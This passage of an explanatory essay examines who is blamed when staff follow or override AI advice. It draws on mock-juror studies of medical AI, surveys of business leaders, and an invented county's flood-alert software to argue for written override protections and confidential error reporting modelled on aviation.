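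These penalties may depend on whether the AI's advice matches normal practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, collected in 2023 and 2024. The study included physicians because German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor 5.45 on average for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same. Both German groups showed the same pattern. Even the lowest American average was above the midpoint, so Americans did not judge the doctor wholly unreasonable for rejecting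 AI advice.

None of these participants decided a real case. They all knew the patient had come to harm, so hindsight may have made every judgement harsher, and the experiments cannot show by how much.

Business leaders disagree about whom to blame when AI makes a consequential error. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 of them. About a quarter blamed the employee using the system, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. The survey concerned companies, but if a county's managers were just as divided, they would not agree on whom to blame after a flood unless the county had assigned the duties beforehand.

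The label on the software can also affect whom people hold responsible. *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, in Accounting Today, cites research showing that people assign more responsibility to a person who shares an unclear task with AI than to one who shares it with another person. This fits Elish's concern about moral crumple zones. But in an experiment by the consultancy BCG with more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, described in Fortune (2026), participants who thought that an AI "employee" had written a document found fewer of its errors and blamed the AI for a mistake instead of themselves. The findings may conflict because people treat a named colleague, even an artificial one, as someone who can take the blame. A county would therefore be wise not to give its triage software a job title.

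### The effect on someone deciding whether to override

Suppose a radiologist thinks 100 AI flags are false, and she is wrong about five of them. If she overruled them all, every missed bleed led to a trial, and real jurors behaved like those in the 2025 experiment, she would lose between three and four cases. If she missed the same five bleeds without AI, she would lose slightly fewer than three. If she accepted every flag and ordered further scans, she would lose none, but 95 patients would have scans they didn't need.

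Few mistakes reach a jury, so her actual risk is much lower. Ordering the scans may also be right, since a 5 per cent chance of bleeding in the brain is serious. But fear of a lawsuit would push her towards another scan even if only one flag in ten thousand were correct. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the follow-up, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

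If people judge the duty officer in the same way, the safest choice for her is to follow the colour of the banner. Ignoring a red banner will count heavily against her if the river floods. An amber banner gives her an excuse to wait, and she risks a reprimand if she wakes the fire chief for nothing. She therefore has a personal reason to do nothing when the banner is amber, even if a camper tells her the water is rising.

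The county can weaken this incentive by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override, whatever happens afterwards. Officers could also record their own view of the gauge before opening the alert, and the county could publish the software's error rates. The mock-juror experiments suggest that both steps would make people judge an officer less harshly, but not that they would make her decisions more accurate. Staff who take a second look only to protect themselves could delay a warning.

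### When to protect people who report errors

In the invented county, two officers had noticed months earlier that a stuck gauge could turn a red alert amber. Neither said anything, because each would have had to admit to overlooking a flood warning. If the county had promised not to punish them, it might have learned of the fault in time.

American aviation has protected pilots who report their own mistakes since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not extend to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Such protection is most useful when only the person reporting knows about the mistake, colleagues could easily repeat it, and the office will correct the cause.

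Protection should not cover people who knowingly took a serious risk or hid the evidence. If the employees who left the stuck-gauge problem out of the manual had understood the danger, they should not escape blame by reporting it after the death. A manager who received honest reports and did nothing should not escape blame either. European aviation law likewise excludes gross negligence and wilful violations from its protection of staff. These limits can discourage reports, because an officer may not know in advance whether others will call her mistake gross negligence. The county can reduce her doubt by publishing examples and letting someone outside her chain of command decide.

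The drowned man's family could fairly object that a no-blame inquiry lets the county forgive itself. The county can therefore hold two inquiries, one to find causes and one to decide blame. Many countries do this after air accidents, when safety investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts or an employer. The Army inquiry into the drone strike in Kuwait looked only for causes. The county's two inquiries should share the gauge readings, call recordings and saved display, but the safety investigators should not pass on what the officer tells them in confidence.
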